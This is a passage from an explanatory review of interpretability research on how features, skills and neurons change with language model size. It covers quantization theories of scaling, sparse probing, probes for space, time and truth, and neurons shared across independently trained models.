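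This saves the theory but makes it harder to test, since a gradual curve no longer counts against discreteness. An abrupt curve is not strong evidence for discreteness either, because there was only one training run per size and a sudden drop may be noise. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

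Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. The gradient of a prediction lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. If two predictions rely on the same mechanism inside the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence, then grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numerical sequence, whatever the number was. In most groups, the predicted token was always the same, usually for a recognisable reason.

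According to the theory, the sizes of these groups should fall with their rank as a power law with exponent −1.083. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows values of α from 0.04 to 0.44, meaning a doubling could remove anything from 3 to 26 per cent of the loss, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory. The method also cannot test whether skills are discrete, because a clustering algorithm returns separate groups either way. Because the method takes a lot of computation, they ran it only on the smallest model, so the results don't show whether larger models keep these quanta and add others.

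Some later work adopts the theory's premises without adding evidence for them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses them to explain why a more expressive architecture should improve faster with scale.

### Why skills might arrive in steps

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the steps that the quantization model assumes. Their model of sparse parity has the correct answer to each subtask built in, as a function g_k, and only needs to learn how strongly to use it. The strength is a product of two parameters, a_k and b_k, much as a signal in a real network passes through two layers of weights:

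output = Σ a_k b_k g_k

Training changes a_k at a rate proportional to b_k, and the other way round. While both are small, each holds the other back. Once they have grown a little, each speeds the other up. The strength R_k = a_k b_k therefore follows an S-shaped curve towards its target value S:

R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) × e^(−2η p_k S T))

where η is the learning rate, p_k the frequency of the subtask and T the training time.

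If a skill starts at a thousandth of its target, and time T is measured so that the exponent for this skill equals −T, the skill reaches 10 per cent of its target after 4.7 units and 90 per cent after 9.1. A skill half as frequent has reached only 9 per cent by the time the first reaches 90. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with a one-layer model, in which learning does not start slowly. There, the rarer skill is already at 68 per cent when the frequent one reaches 90. Layered weights with small starting values can thus make a model learn skills one after another without indivisible units, with each skill rising steeply but continuously.

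Nam, Fonseca and colleagues fitted one constant to a network with a single subtask and could then predict when a two-layer network would learn each of five subtasks during training. A small transformer trained on the same task also learned the subtasks at times that followed the predicted power law.

In their account, a real network needs several neurons for each subtask, and four per subtask fitted their results. A network with six neurons should then have the first skill in full and the second at half strength, so each skill develops gradually over a short range of sizes. The trained networks varied considerably around this prediction, and some used their neurons for rare subtasks instead of frequent ones. For small networks, then, the premise that the most useful skills, or quanta, are learned first holds only on average.

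### Skills that depend on other skills

The quantization model and the solvable model both treat quanta as independent. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that even unrelated skills affect each other during training. They trained a network on two separate parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Performance on the rare task began to improve quickly only when the network had learned the frequent one.

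They attribute this "domino effect" to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for large models, partly evens out the size of these moves, and in the extreme case only the sign of each gradient matters. Until the model has learned the frequent task, that task has the larger gradient and determines nearly all the signs. After that, the rare task determines them, and the model learns it at full speed.

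Their domino model is the limiting case, in which a network learns skills strictly one after another and each takes the same time. The network therefore learns the *n*th skill after a time proportional to *n*, rather than n^(α+1) as in the quantization model. The loss should then fall faster with training, with exponent α instead of the α/(α+1) that Michaud and colleagues derived. Results for networks trained on multitask sparse parity were between the two predictions. Both theories give the same exponent for model size.

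A third model in the same paper also gives a different exponent for size. It has 1,000 skills but fewer parameters than that, so the directions in parameter space that serve different skills must overlap. For frequencies proportional to 1/k, the quantization model gives an exponent of zero, but simulations with overlap gave 0.34, which happens to be the value reported for the Chinchilla models. We therefore cannot convert an exponent measured on real models into the frequencies of quanta unless we know how much the skills interfere.

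Skills can also build on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a network trained to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to learn the third task right after it had learned the other two. As a control, Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, which the network learned much later. The network had evidently reused the first two results. In simulations of such chains, even the most frequent skill could be learned last, because it depended on the others.

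Language models also seem to learn in a stable order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks at intervals during training. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late, and they mostly learned composite tasks after the component tasks. The orders in different models had an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical orders. This is good evidence that the order is similar across model sizes, but it doesn't show whether models learn tasks in discrete steps. The researchers counted a task as learned when a model first passed a fixed accuracy, and a model that improves gradually also passes that accuracy at a specific point in training. When they instead set the threshold relative to each model's own best accuracy, the order was no longer consistent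 across models.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines frequency and dependence in one rule. A network should next learn the quantum with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity. Demand is how often examples need the quantum, and conditional complexity is how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, learning to compute x⁸ is much easier for a network that can already square numbers.

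One experiment used parity tasks arranged in a hierarchy. With 64 separate tasks, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop for a single task. Another experiment used a polygenic task with known parts, in which the answer was 0 only if a private parity and a shared parity were both 1. A network that has learned neither parity can do no better than a loss of about 0.81 bits. A network that has learned only the private parity can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0 but does no better than chance when it is 1, so its average loss is half a bit. In training, the loss on such a task leveled off near half a bit, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared parity.

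Another result fits poorly with the idea of a fixed list of quanta. When Minniti and colleagues asked the network for composite results much more often than for their components, it mostly learned the composites first, apparently by computing them directly. The functions were the same, but the steps in which the network learned them depended on the mix of data. Two models of different sizes could therefore learn the same functions in different steps if their training data differed.

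The premise that the use of quanta follows a power law remains the least tested, since nobody has counted how often each quantum is needed in language. Minniti and colleagues suggest that the power law might arise because a few general computations, such as recognising a noun phrase, are used in almost every text, while many specialised ones are each used rarely. If the number of computations rises and the use of each falls at suitably matched rates as they become more specialised, a power law follows. This is plausible, but it replaces the assumption of a power law with an assumption about those rates.

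They also relax the assumption that all quanta take up equal space. If the space that quantum *k* needs grows in proportion to *k*, a network of twice the size holds only 1.4 times as many quanta. The only ordinary transformer they studied turns numerals into English number names, and they acknowledge that the theory is untested on natural language and large language models.

### Finer approximation, without discrete units

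An older family of theories predicts the same smooth curves without quanta. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a network as fitting a smooth function. Real inputs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, a curved surface whose dimension *d* is the number of ways the inputs vary. Photographs of one face, for example, might vary in the angle of the head and the direction of the light.

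A network with N parameters can divide this surface into roughly N regions and fit a simple function in each. The width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the network fits a straight line or plane in each region, its error is proportional to the width squared. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

In eight dimensions, halving the width of the regions requires 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters and reduces the loss to a sixteenth of its previous value. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 29 per cent.

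Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation for networks trained to imitate random networks, where they could vary *d*. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to dataset size and found a less clear relation on standard image collections. It also reports that merging image categories into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, while changing the images or adding noise to them strongly affected the exponents. This fits a theory in which the shape of the input data sets the exponent. The quantization model could accommodate this result but gives no particular reason to expect it.

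Bahri and colleagues derive the same behaviour from a spectrum, which writes the function to be learned as a sum of components ordered by strength. For data on a circle, the components would be waves of increasing frequency. If the strength of component *i* falls as i^−(1+α), a network that captures the first N components is left with a loss proportional to N^−α. This is the same sum as in the quantization model, but the terms differ, because a network can fit a wave to any degree and a high-frequency wave need not correspond to a concept or a skill.

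### What should happen when a model doubles in size

These theories and the interference account from the toy networks can explain the same improvement in loss by quite different changes inside the network. The comparison below assumes that a model's parameter count doubles while its depth stays the same, so its width grows by a factor of about 1.4.

| Account | Number of features | Cleanness of existing features |
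|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Grows, with up to twice as many quanta | No direct prediction |
| Smooth approximation | No separate units to count, but about twice as many regions | Continuous features become slightly more precise |
| Interference, under strong superposition | Unchanged | Improves, as squared overlaps fall by about 29 per cent |

The accounts are compatible. The quanta a larger network adds are the rarest so far, so their features are seldom active and cause little interference. A network doubled in size could therefore gain many features and still represent its old ones with less interference. It could also represent a continuous feature, such as a position on a map, in finer detail.

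We cannot choose between these theories from a smooth loss curve, partly because averaging hides the steps that would distinguish quantization from the rest. Each theory also depends on a quantity that nobody has measured independently for language. For example, the Pythia exponent of 0.083 could arise if how often quanta are used fell with exponent 1.083, or from smooth approximation on a surface of about 48 dimensions, where doubling the model's size makes each region 1.4 per cent narrower.

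Even the exponent depends on how one fits the curve. Michaud and colleagues describe the Pythia losses as a plain power law in the number of parameters. Liu, Liu and Gore, who study interference, allowed for a constant floor and got an exponent of 0.91 in width for four model families, including Pythia. This corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 in parameters, depending on how depth grows with width, which is about four to five times the exponent from the plain power law. The interference account predicts that loss falls in proportion to one over width, but Bahri and colleagues derive the same law in a different way for very wide networks trained on a fixed amount of data.

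Losses on individual tokens would be more informative, provided that researchers train several networks of each size from different starting weights. If the loss on a given token always dropped at the same network size, noise could not explain the drop. Researchers would still have to look for the relevant feature in the smaller networks' activations to find out whether those networks lacked it or had it with too much interference to use.

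## Which concepts can be read from larger networks but not smaller ones

Researchers can look for a feature in smaller networks by choosing a concept in advance and training a probe for it on networks of several sizes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) traces probing to neuroscience, where researchers used linear decoders to study what biological neural networks represent.

### Probes and sparse probes

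To build a probe for French, a researcher collects passages labelled as French or not French, runs them through the network and records the activations a₁, a₂, …, a_d of one layer. The probe is a set of weights and an offset *b*, chosen so that

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

is positive for French passages and negative for the rest. The network itself stays as it was. The researcher then measures how well the probe does on passages that played no part in choosing the weights.

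A sparse probe gives nonzero weights to at most *k* neurons. With k = 1, it is a threshold on one neuron. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with hundreds, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. Finding the best set of neurons is hard because even the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons per layer, and therefore about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. To compare model sizes, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, fitted a probe with many neurons as a shortcut, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this until only one neuron was left.

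They scored probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A neuron that fires on all French text and on an equal amount of Spanish has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A neuron that fires on a third of French tokens and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5.

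### Three patterns in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all the models on the same text, in the same order and for the same number of steps, so differences in training data can't explain differences between the models. The probes covered more than 100 yes-or-no concepts in ten collections, including parts of speech, programming languages, 21 compound words such as "social security", and facts about people such as their occupation. For each concept, the researchers reduced *k*, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to 1 and recorded the F1 score in each model's best layer.

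Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but the trend varied by type of concept. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with size. Facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, and some of them had a closely matching neuron only in the larger models. Some of the simplest properties of the text were instead most concentrated in the smallest models. Some individual concepts followed none of these patterns and seemed to gain or lose a matching neuron at random.

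Gurnee and colleagues explain the first two patterns with the quantization model, placing parts of speech and compound words early in the order of learning and facts about people late. For the third, they propose neuron splitting. A small model may have one neuron for words in all capitals, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. If each of these three neurons covers a third of the cases, the best single neuron has an F1 of 0.5, although the three together reach 1. The larger model would then appear to have lost a feature when it had gained finer ones. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They suggest testing whether the sum of a few neurons in a large model predicts the value of the coarse neuron in a small one.

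However, superposition can produce the same scores, because neurons that each respond to many unrelated things can jointly identify a concept that none of them identifies alone. In Pythia 1B, for example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to "social security" and to much else, but whose summed activation separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Checking which neurons fire together can sometimes distinguish superposition from a concept made up of several features. If a network represents "athlete" as a union of narrower features, only the neuron for an athlete's own sport should fire on their name. The check fails when a concept is a combination of features that are all present at once. A network might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", and these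 would all fire together without any superposition.

A high F1 score also doesn't prove that a larger model has a neuron "dedicated" to a fact, because the neuron may respond to other things too. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score much. Larger models also have more neurons to choose from. The largest Pythia model has 524,288 neurons and the smallest has 12,288, so the best match comes from a pool 43 times as large and should be somewhat better even if nothing else changes. Pool size can't be the whole explanation, since the larger pool did little for parts of speech and compound words.

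The Pythia results are therefore decent evidence that networks of different sizes distribute concepts differently over their neurons, but much weaker evidence that small networks lack the concepts. Even if no single neuron in a small model matches a fact about a person, the fact may still be readable from a direction that involves hundreds of neurons.

### What removing the French neuron shows

Gurnee and colleagues also tested what happens when a neuron that fires on French text is fixed at zero. This raised the loss on French sequences by 8 per cent on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

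The result implies that the large model depends far less on any single French neuron, but not that it represents French less clearly or that its French neuron responds to more unrelated things. The large model may have several neurons with much the same function, so that removing one has little effect. It may also have separate neurons for French verbs, French names and so on. A sparse probe is poorly suited to finding redundant neurons, because it leaves out any neuron that adds nothing to the ones it already uses. Removing whole groups of French neurons from both models would be more informative.

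The effect shrank 40-fold while the number of neurons grew 43-fold, but two models are too few to establish a general relationship between effect size and neuron count.

Removing single neurons for facts about people had very little effect on how well the models classified people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive. Either the models had already computed the fact elsewhere and the neurons only responded to it, or other neurons compensated for the removed neuron.

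### Places and dates

Probes for locations and dates predict numbers instead of a yes or no. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, artworks and news events through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. They report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

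The table gives these scores alongside the error on a harder test, in which the researchers left an entire country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on it. For each name tested, the error is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

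| What the probe predicts | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | Held-out error, 7B | Held-out error, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.473 | 0.433 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
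| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.122 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.264 | 0.200 |

R² rose with model size on every dataset, and no concept appeared to be absent at one size and present at the next. The gains were small for well-known places and larger for obscure ones. Even the 70B model's map of New York was poor, and the probe's predictions for a borough missing from its training data were not much better than chance.

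The held-out errors matter because the probe, rather than the network, can supply part of the concept. Suppose a network has a yes-or-no feature for each country but no map. A linear probe can multiply each country feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, which gives a good estimate of latitude for every place. The geography would then come from the labels used to train the probe. Such a probe should fail on a country left out of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes got worse on missing countries but remained clearly better than chance and put those countries in roughly the right relative position. They call this weak evidence that the models represent space, and note that features for regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

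On this harder test, larger models have almost no advantage for places in the world and in the United States. The 13B model had the lowest error on countries left out of the probe's training data, at 0.156. The higher R² of the 70B model may therefore reflect better knowledge of which region a place belongs to rather than a better map. For dates, the larger model also did better on periods left out of the training data, so time is stronger evidence than place that a representation improves with scale.

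Gurnee and Tegmark also ran their probes on Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and again found more accurate representations in larger models. Representations were much more accurate in the Llama-2 family than in Pythia, and they suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The largest Pythia model is almost the same size as the smallest Llama-2 model, so someone comparing models across the two families could easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of size.

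At least one of these models uses the information that the probes read. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2 7B whose activation tracks release dates, and setting it to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data to fit curved shapes for time and space in Llama-2 7B, but only studied that model, so we don't know whether the shapes change with model size.

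### Truth

Pythia models seem to have no single neuron for falsehood. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for whether factual statements were true or false, probes that used few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept rising as they added neurons, until it reached 90 per cent with about 1,024. They suspected that even this probe had picked up something like how unexpected a word was.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction instead of a neuron. They recorded the activations of the three Llama-2 models on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. For comparisons between numbers, the picture changed with size:

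- In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" did so in opposite directions.
- In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction.

This is probably the best-known example of a feature that seems to appear only in larger models. But the plot shows only the most prominent directions, and the 7B model could represent truth along a direction that varies too little to appear there. In that case, truth becomes more prominent with size but is already present in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across the layers of the 13B model. True and false statements about cities first separated in the opposite direction from their negations, and in later layers both separated in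 the same direction. A smaller model might go through the same progression without getting as far.

The transfer tests are better evidence. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with over 95 per cent accuracy in the 13B and 70B models, and probes generally transferred better in larger models. A good fit to the training statements alone would prove nothing, because a linear probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any labels, and these probes had more than 4,096 weights and only about 3,200 training statements.

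A truth probe might also detect how probable a sentence is, since true sentences are often more probable. This relation reverses for negated statements. The 70B model gives "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", which would make the sentence false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of these datasets, so the truth probes must detect something besides probability. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the experiments do not distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

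To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true". They computed the direction as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. An effect of 1 means that the model treats false statements as true with as much confidence as it does true ones. With a direction computed from number comparisons, the effect on statements about Spanish vocabulary was 0.26 in the 13B model and 0.66 in the 70B model. With one computed from statements about cities and their negations, the effect was 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model. A direction computed from probable and improbable text also had an effect of about 0.7 in both models, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. These interventions are therefore weak evidence for a truth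 feature that gets stronger with scale.

### Features shared between languages

A network could represent smallness with separate features for English, French and Chinese, or with the same features for all three. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the same core features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it was asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

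If this holds generally, increasing a model's size can merge features as well as split them. Three features for smallness merge into one shared feature, for example, even though a single feature for capital letters splits into three. A larger model could therefore represent more information overall while using fewer features for some of it.

The finding is based on two models. The features are latents of a learned dictionary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Haiku using a dictionary of 30 million latents, which they describe as an incomplete and imperfect substitute for the model. A dictionary that divides concepts more finely could show less overlap in the same network, so the ratio may depend partly on the dictionaries.

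The measured overlap between the features active in two versions of a text also depends on the text's length. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary checks of this measure, which divides the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 60 features and 40 are common to both, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. The overlap rose with text length. In matching English and French paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, while in unrelated texts the first sentences overlapped more. This suggests that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, rather than that stray activations pile up, and that comparisons between model sizes should use texts of equal length.

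In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers. They varied the mix of languages in the training data, so their results support the existence of shared features but not an effect of model size.

Outside language, Yang, Yang and Parsan report in *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction* that dictionaries trained on ESM2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter protein model, captured "significantly more biological concepts" than dictionaries trained on smaller models. This fits the pattern that rarer concepts become readable as models grow. As with Haiku, both the dictionaries and the models differ in this comparison.

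### The choice of concepts, and newer models

A probe can only find concepts that a researcher thought to look for, and what it finds depends on the choice of examples. If a dataset for "politician" contains only names of people, the probe cannot tell a feature for politicians from one for anything political. If it contains politicians and random words, the probe may detect people instead. This is a particular problem for studies of model size because, as Gurnee and colleagues warn, larger models may use more specific features, so a set of concepts that suits a small model may suit a large one badly. A fixed list can show that a larger model has gained a listed concept, but it will miss most of the others the model has gained.

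Most of these size comparisons date from 2023 and use models that are now old and, for Pythia, small. Among newer work, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) comes closest to repeating them. It trained probes for concepts such as ambition on seven language models of several families and sizes, then tracked the probes' output word by word through 32-sentence stories where only two sentences contained the concept. All seven models showed similar trends. Ambition is a common idea, and its stability across models resembles that of parts of speech in Pythia.

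*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared single neurons and small groups of neurons with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, in Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen 3, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The neurons did at least as well as the transcoders in sparse probing on every model, but they did not cleanly represent pairs of adjacent words at all, which the transcoders did easily. According to the paper, sparse probes can be accurate even when no unit represents the concept.

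It also reports an exception in Gemma 4 26B, where neurons matched word pairs in 20.1 per cent of cases. According to the paper, this is far more than should be possible in a dense model, in which every token passes through all the neurons. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Results for compound words changed little across the Pythia models, which are all dense. Whether such concepts get their own neurons may depend on a network's architecture as well as its size.

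## Neurons that recur across independently trained models

Comparing two independently trained networks can reveal features that nobody thought to probe for. Each network starts from random weights, so there is no particular reason for a neuron in one to resemble any neuron in the other. If a neuron in each fires on the same inputs, both networks have probably learned the same feature of the data.

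### GPT-2 from five random starts

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such pairs among five models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and computed the Pearson correlation between each neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four.

The Pearson correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose one neuron has activations 0, 0, 4, 0 and 1 on five tokens. A second neuron with activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 correlates perfectly with it, because the measure ignores scale. A third neuron with activations 0, 4, 4, 0 and 2 also fires strongly on the second token, so its correlation with the first neuron is only 0.58.

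With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match for any neuron will correlate with it somewhat by chance. To set a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues replaced each layer's neurons with randomly weighted mixtures of them, which keeps most of the layer's information but destroys the individual neurons. The baseline was the correlation between the neuron being matched and its best match among these mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best real match exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over the other four models.

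In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met the criterion for universality. Most had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular word or letter, a comma in the previous token, medical text, or places in Canada. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of monosemantic neurons. Many had near-duplicates in the same model, so the number of universal neurons overstates the number of features they represent.

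The share of universal neurons was 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small and a little over 1 per cent in GPT-2 medium. The number of universal neurons also fell, from about 1,530 to 1,253, although GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons. But in Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, the share was only 1.26 per cent. The share therefore differed about as much between two models of the same size as between two models of different sizes, and Gurnee and colleagues left the effect of scale an open question.

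The share also depends on the cut-off and the length of training. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five versions of GPT-2 small. After 300,000 training steps, 11.3 per cent of neurons beat the baseline by 0.4, 5.7 per cent by 0.5 and 2.4 per cent by 0.6. At the 0.5 cut-off, the share had been 4.7 per cent after 100,000 steps. Over 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. This is surprising because the others make up about 95 per cent of the neurons, and someone should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

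### Mutual nearest neighbours

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues measured the effect of size by counting shared neurons in language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and in vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion. They call these Rosetta neurons, a term from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), in which Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher matched neurons across eight vision models with different designs and training tasks. After grouping duplicates, the 2023 team typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, colours and parts of objects.

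For the 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of the same text through two language models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. Different families split text into tokens differently. If one model splits "neurons" into "neuron" and "s", and the other into "neur" and "ons", the only boundaries they share are at the start and end of the word. In such cases, the researchers treated the whole word as one position and averaged each neuron's activations over it. They then computed the Pearson correlation, over all positions, between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other.

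A pair counts as a match if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning the one it correlates with most strongly. Suppose one model has neurons A1 and A2, the other has B1 and B2, and the correlations are these:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A1 and B1 match. A2 correlates best with B1, but B1 correlates better with A1, so A2 and B2 stay unmatched. If the correlation between A2 and B1 were 0.1 instead of 0.6, A2 and B2 would match at a correlation of just 0.2, because the rule sets no minimum.

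The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The pairs ranged in size from Pythia-160M with a model of about 125 million parameters to OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B. In some comparisons, a neuron counted only if it had a match in two other families. For vision, the researchers matched image-recognition models from three families (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) with diffusion models, which generate images, using 50,000 generated pictures as the shared inputs.

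### A growing number and a shrinking share

The number of Rosetta neurons rose with size in every comparison of these families, roughly as a power law:

number of Rosetta neurons = c · N^α

The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as N^α, where N is the average number of neurons in the matched models. The fitted exponents α were between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. With α = 0.6, ten times the neurons gives 10^0.6, or about four times, as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about 40 per cent of its former value. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50, over which the number of Rosetta neurons would grow about tenfold and their share would fall to about a fifth. Because the share falls, someone who examined randomly chosen neurons could easily conclude that shared neurons were disappearing even as their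 number grew.

The exponent is smaller if we measure size in parameters. From the smallest language models to the largest, the parameter count grew about 300-fold while the number of neurons grew 50-fold. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has about five times as many neurons and, at α = 0.6, about 2.6 times as many Rosetta neurons.

The power-law fits have R² around 0.99, but several curves contain only three model sizes, and almost any steady increase fits a power law well over three points. The curve for Pythia and OPT is better evidence because it contains six model sizes.

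The matching rule could produce matches by chance. In a table of independent random numbers, about half of all neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour. Dravid and colleagues ran two controls to test for this. In untrained networks with random weights, they found few matches and no systematic increase with size. In trained networks, they shuffled the positions of one model's activations before computing correlations. This preserved each neuron's range of activations but paired its response to one piece of text with the other neuron's response to a different piece. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no systematic trend. Having more candidate neurons therefore can't explain the power law unless the neurons also share responses to the text.

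However, the controls don't show that the matches are close. Two neurons that both respond slightly more to code than to prose might be each other's nearest neighbour only because neither has a better match, and shuffling the inputs would remove this weak match along with the strong ones. The researchers tried looser rules, which accepted a pair if each neuron was among the other's few closest, and the exponents hardly changed. A stricter rule that counted only pairs above a minimum correlation, as in the GPT-2 studies, would show whether close matches follow the same law.

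The amount of text could also affect the estimated exponent. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about ten times in 10 million, which is too few to reliably measure the correlation between two neurons that respond to it. If larger models share more neurons for rare features, the method could miss more of their matches and underestimate the exponent. Dravid and colleagues varied the number of tokens from a thousand to 100 million for one pair of models, and the set of matches became more stable with more tokens.

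DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was the one family that did not follow the power law, showing no steady increase in Rosetta neurons with size. Its training includes an extra constraint that keeps some statistics of its intermediate activations close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect this changes how the model distributes features across neurons. They have not tested this explanation, but the exception means the power law depends on how a model is trained, so it may also fail for other new training methods.

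### Selectivity

Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the remaining neurons did not. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect.

In language models, the researchers measured each neuron's selectivity from its output. When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. They compared the direction of this vector with the direction of every token in the language model head. If a neuron promotes years and little else, its vector points towards the tokens for years and is nearly perpendicular to the rest.

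They summarised these comparisons by their excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and the rest are close together. To compute it, one subtracts the mean from each value, divides by the standard deviation, averages the fourth powers and subtracts 3. The excess kurtosis of a bell curve is zero. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 had the same high similarity to a neuron's vector and the others had zero similarity, it would be about 95.

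The average score of Rosetta neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero. Matching uses only activations and this score uses only weights, so the method doesn't guarantee the gap. But the score misses neurons that act mainly through later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with high kurtosis become common only after about the middle of a model. In some models, including Pythia-6.9B, Rosetta neurons were more concentrated in the early layers, and Dravid and colleagues found no consistent depth profile across sizes. Some of the change in the average could therefore come from where the matched neurons are located. Comparing neurons at the same relative depth would control for this.

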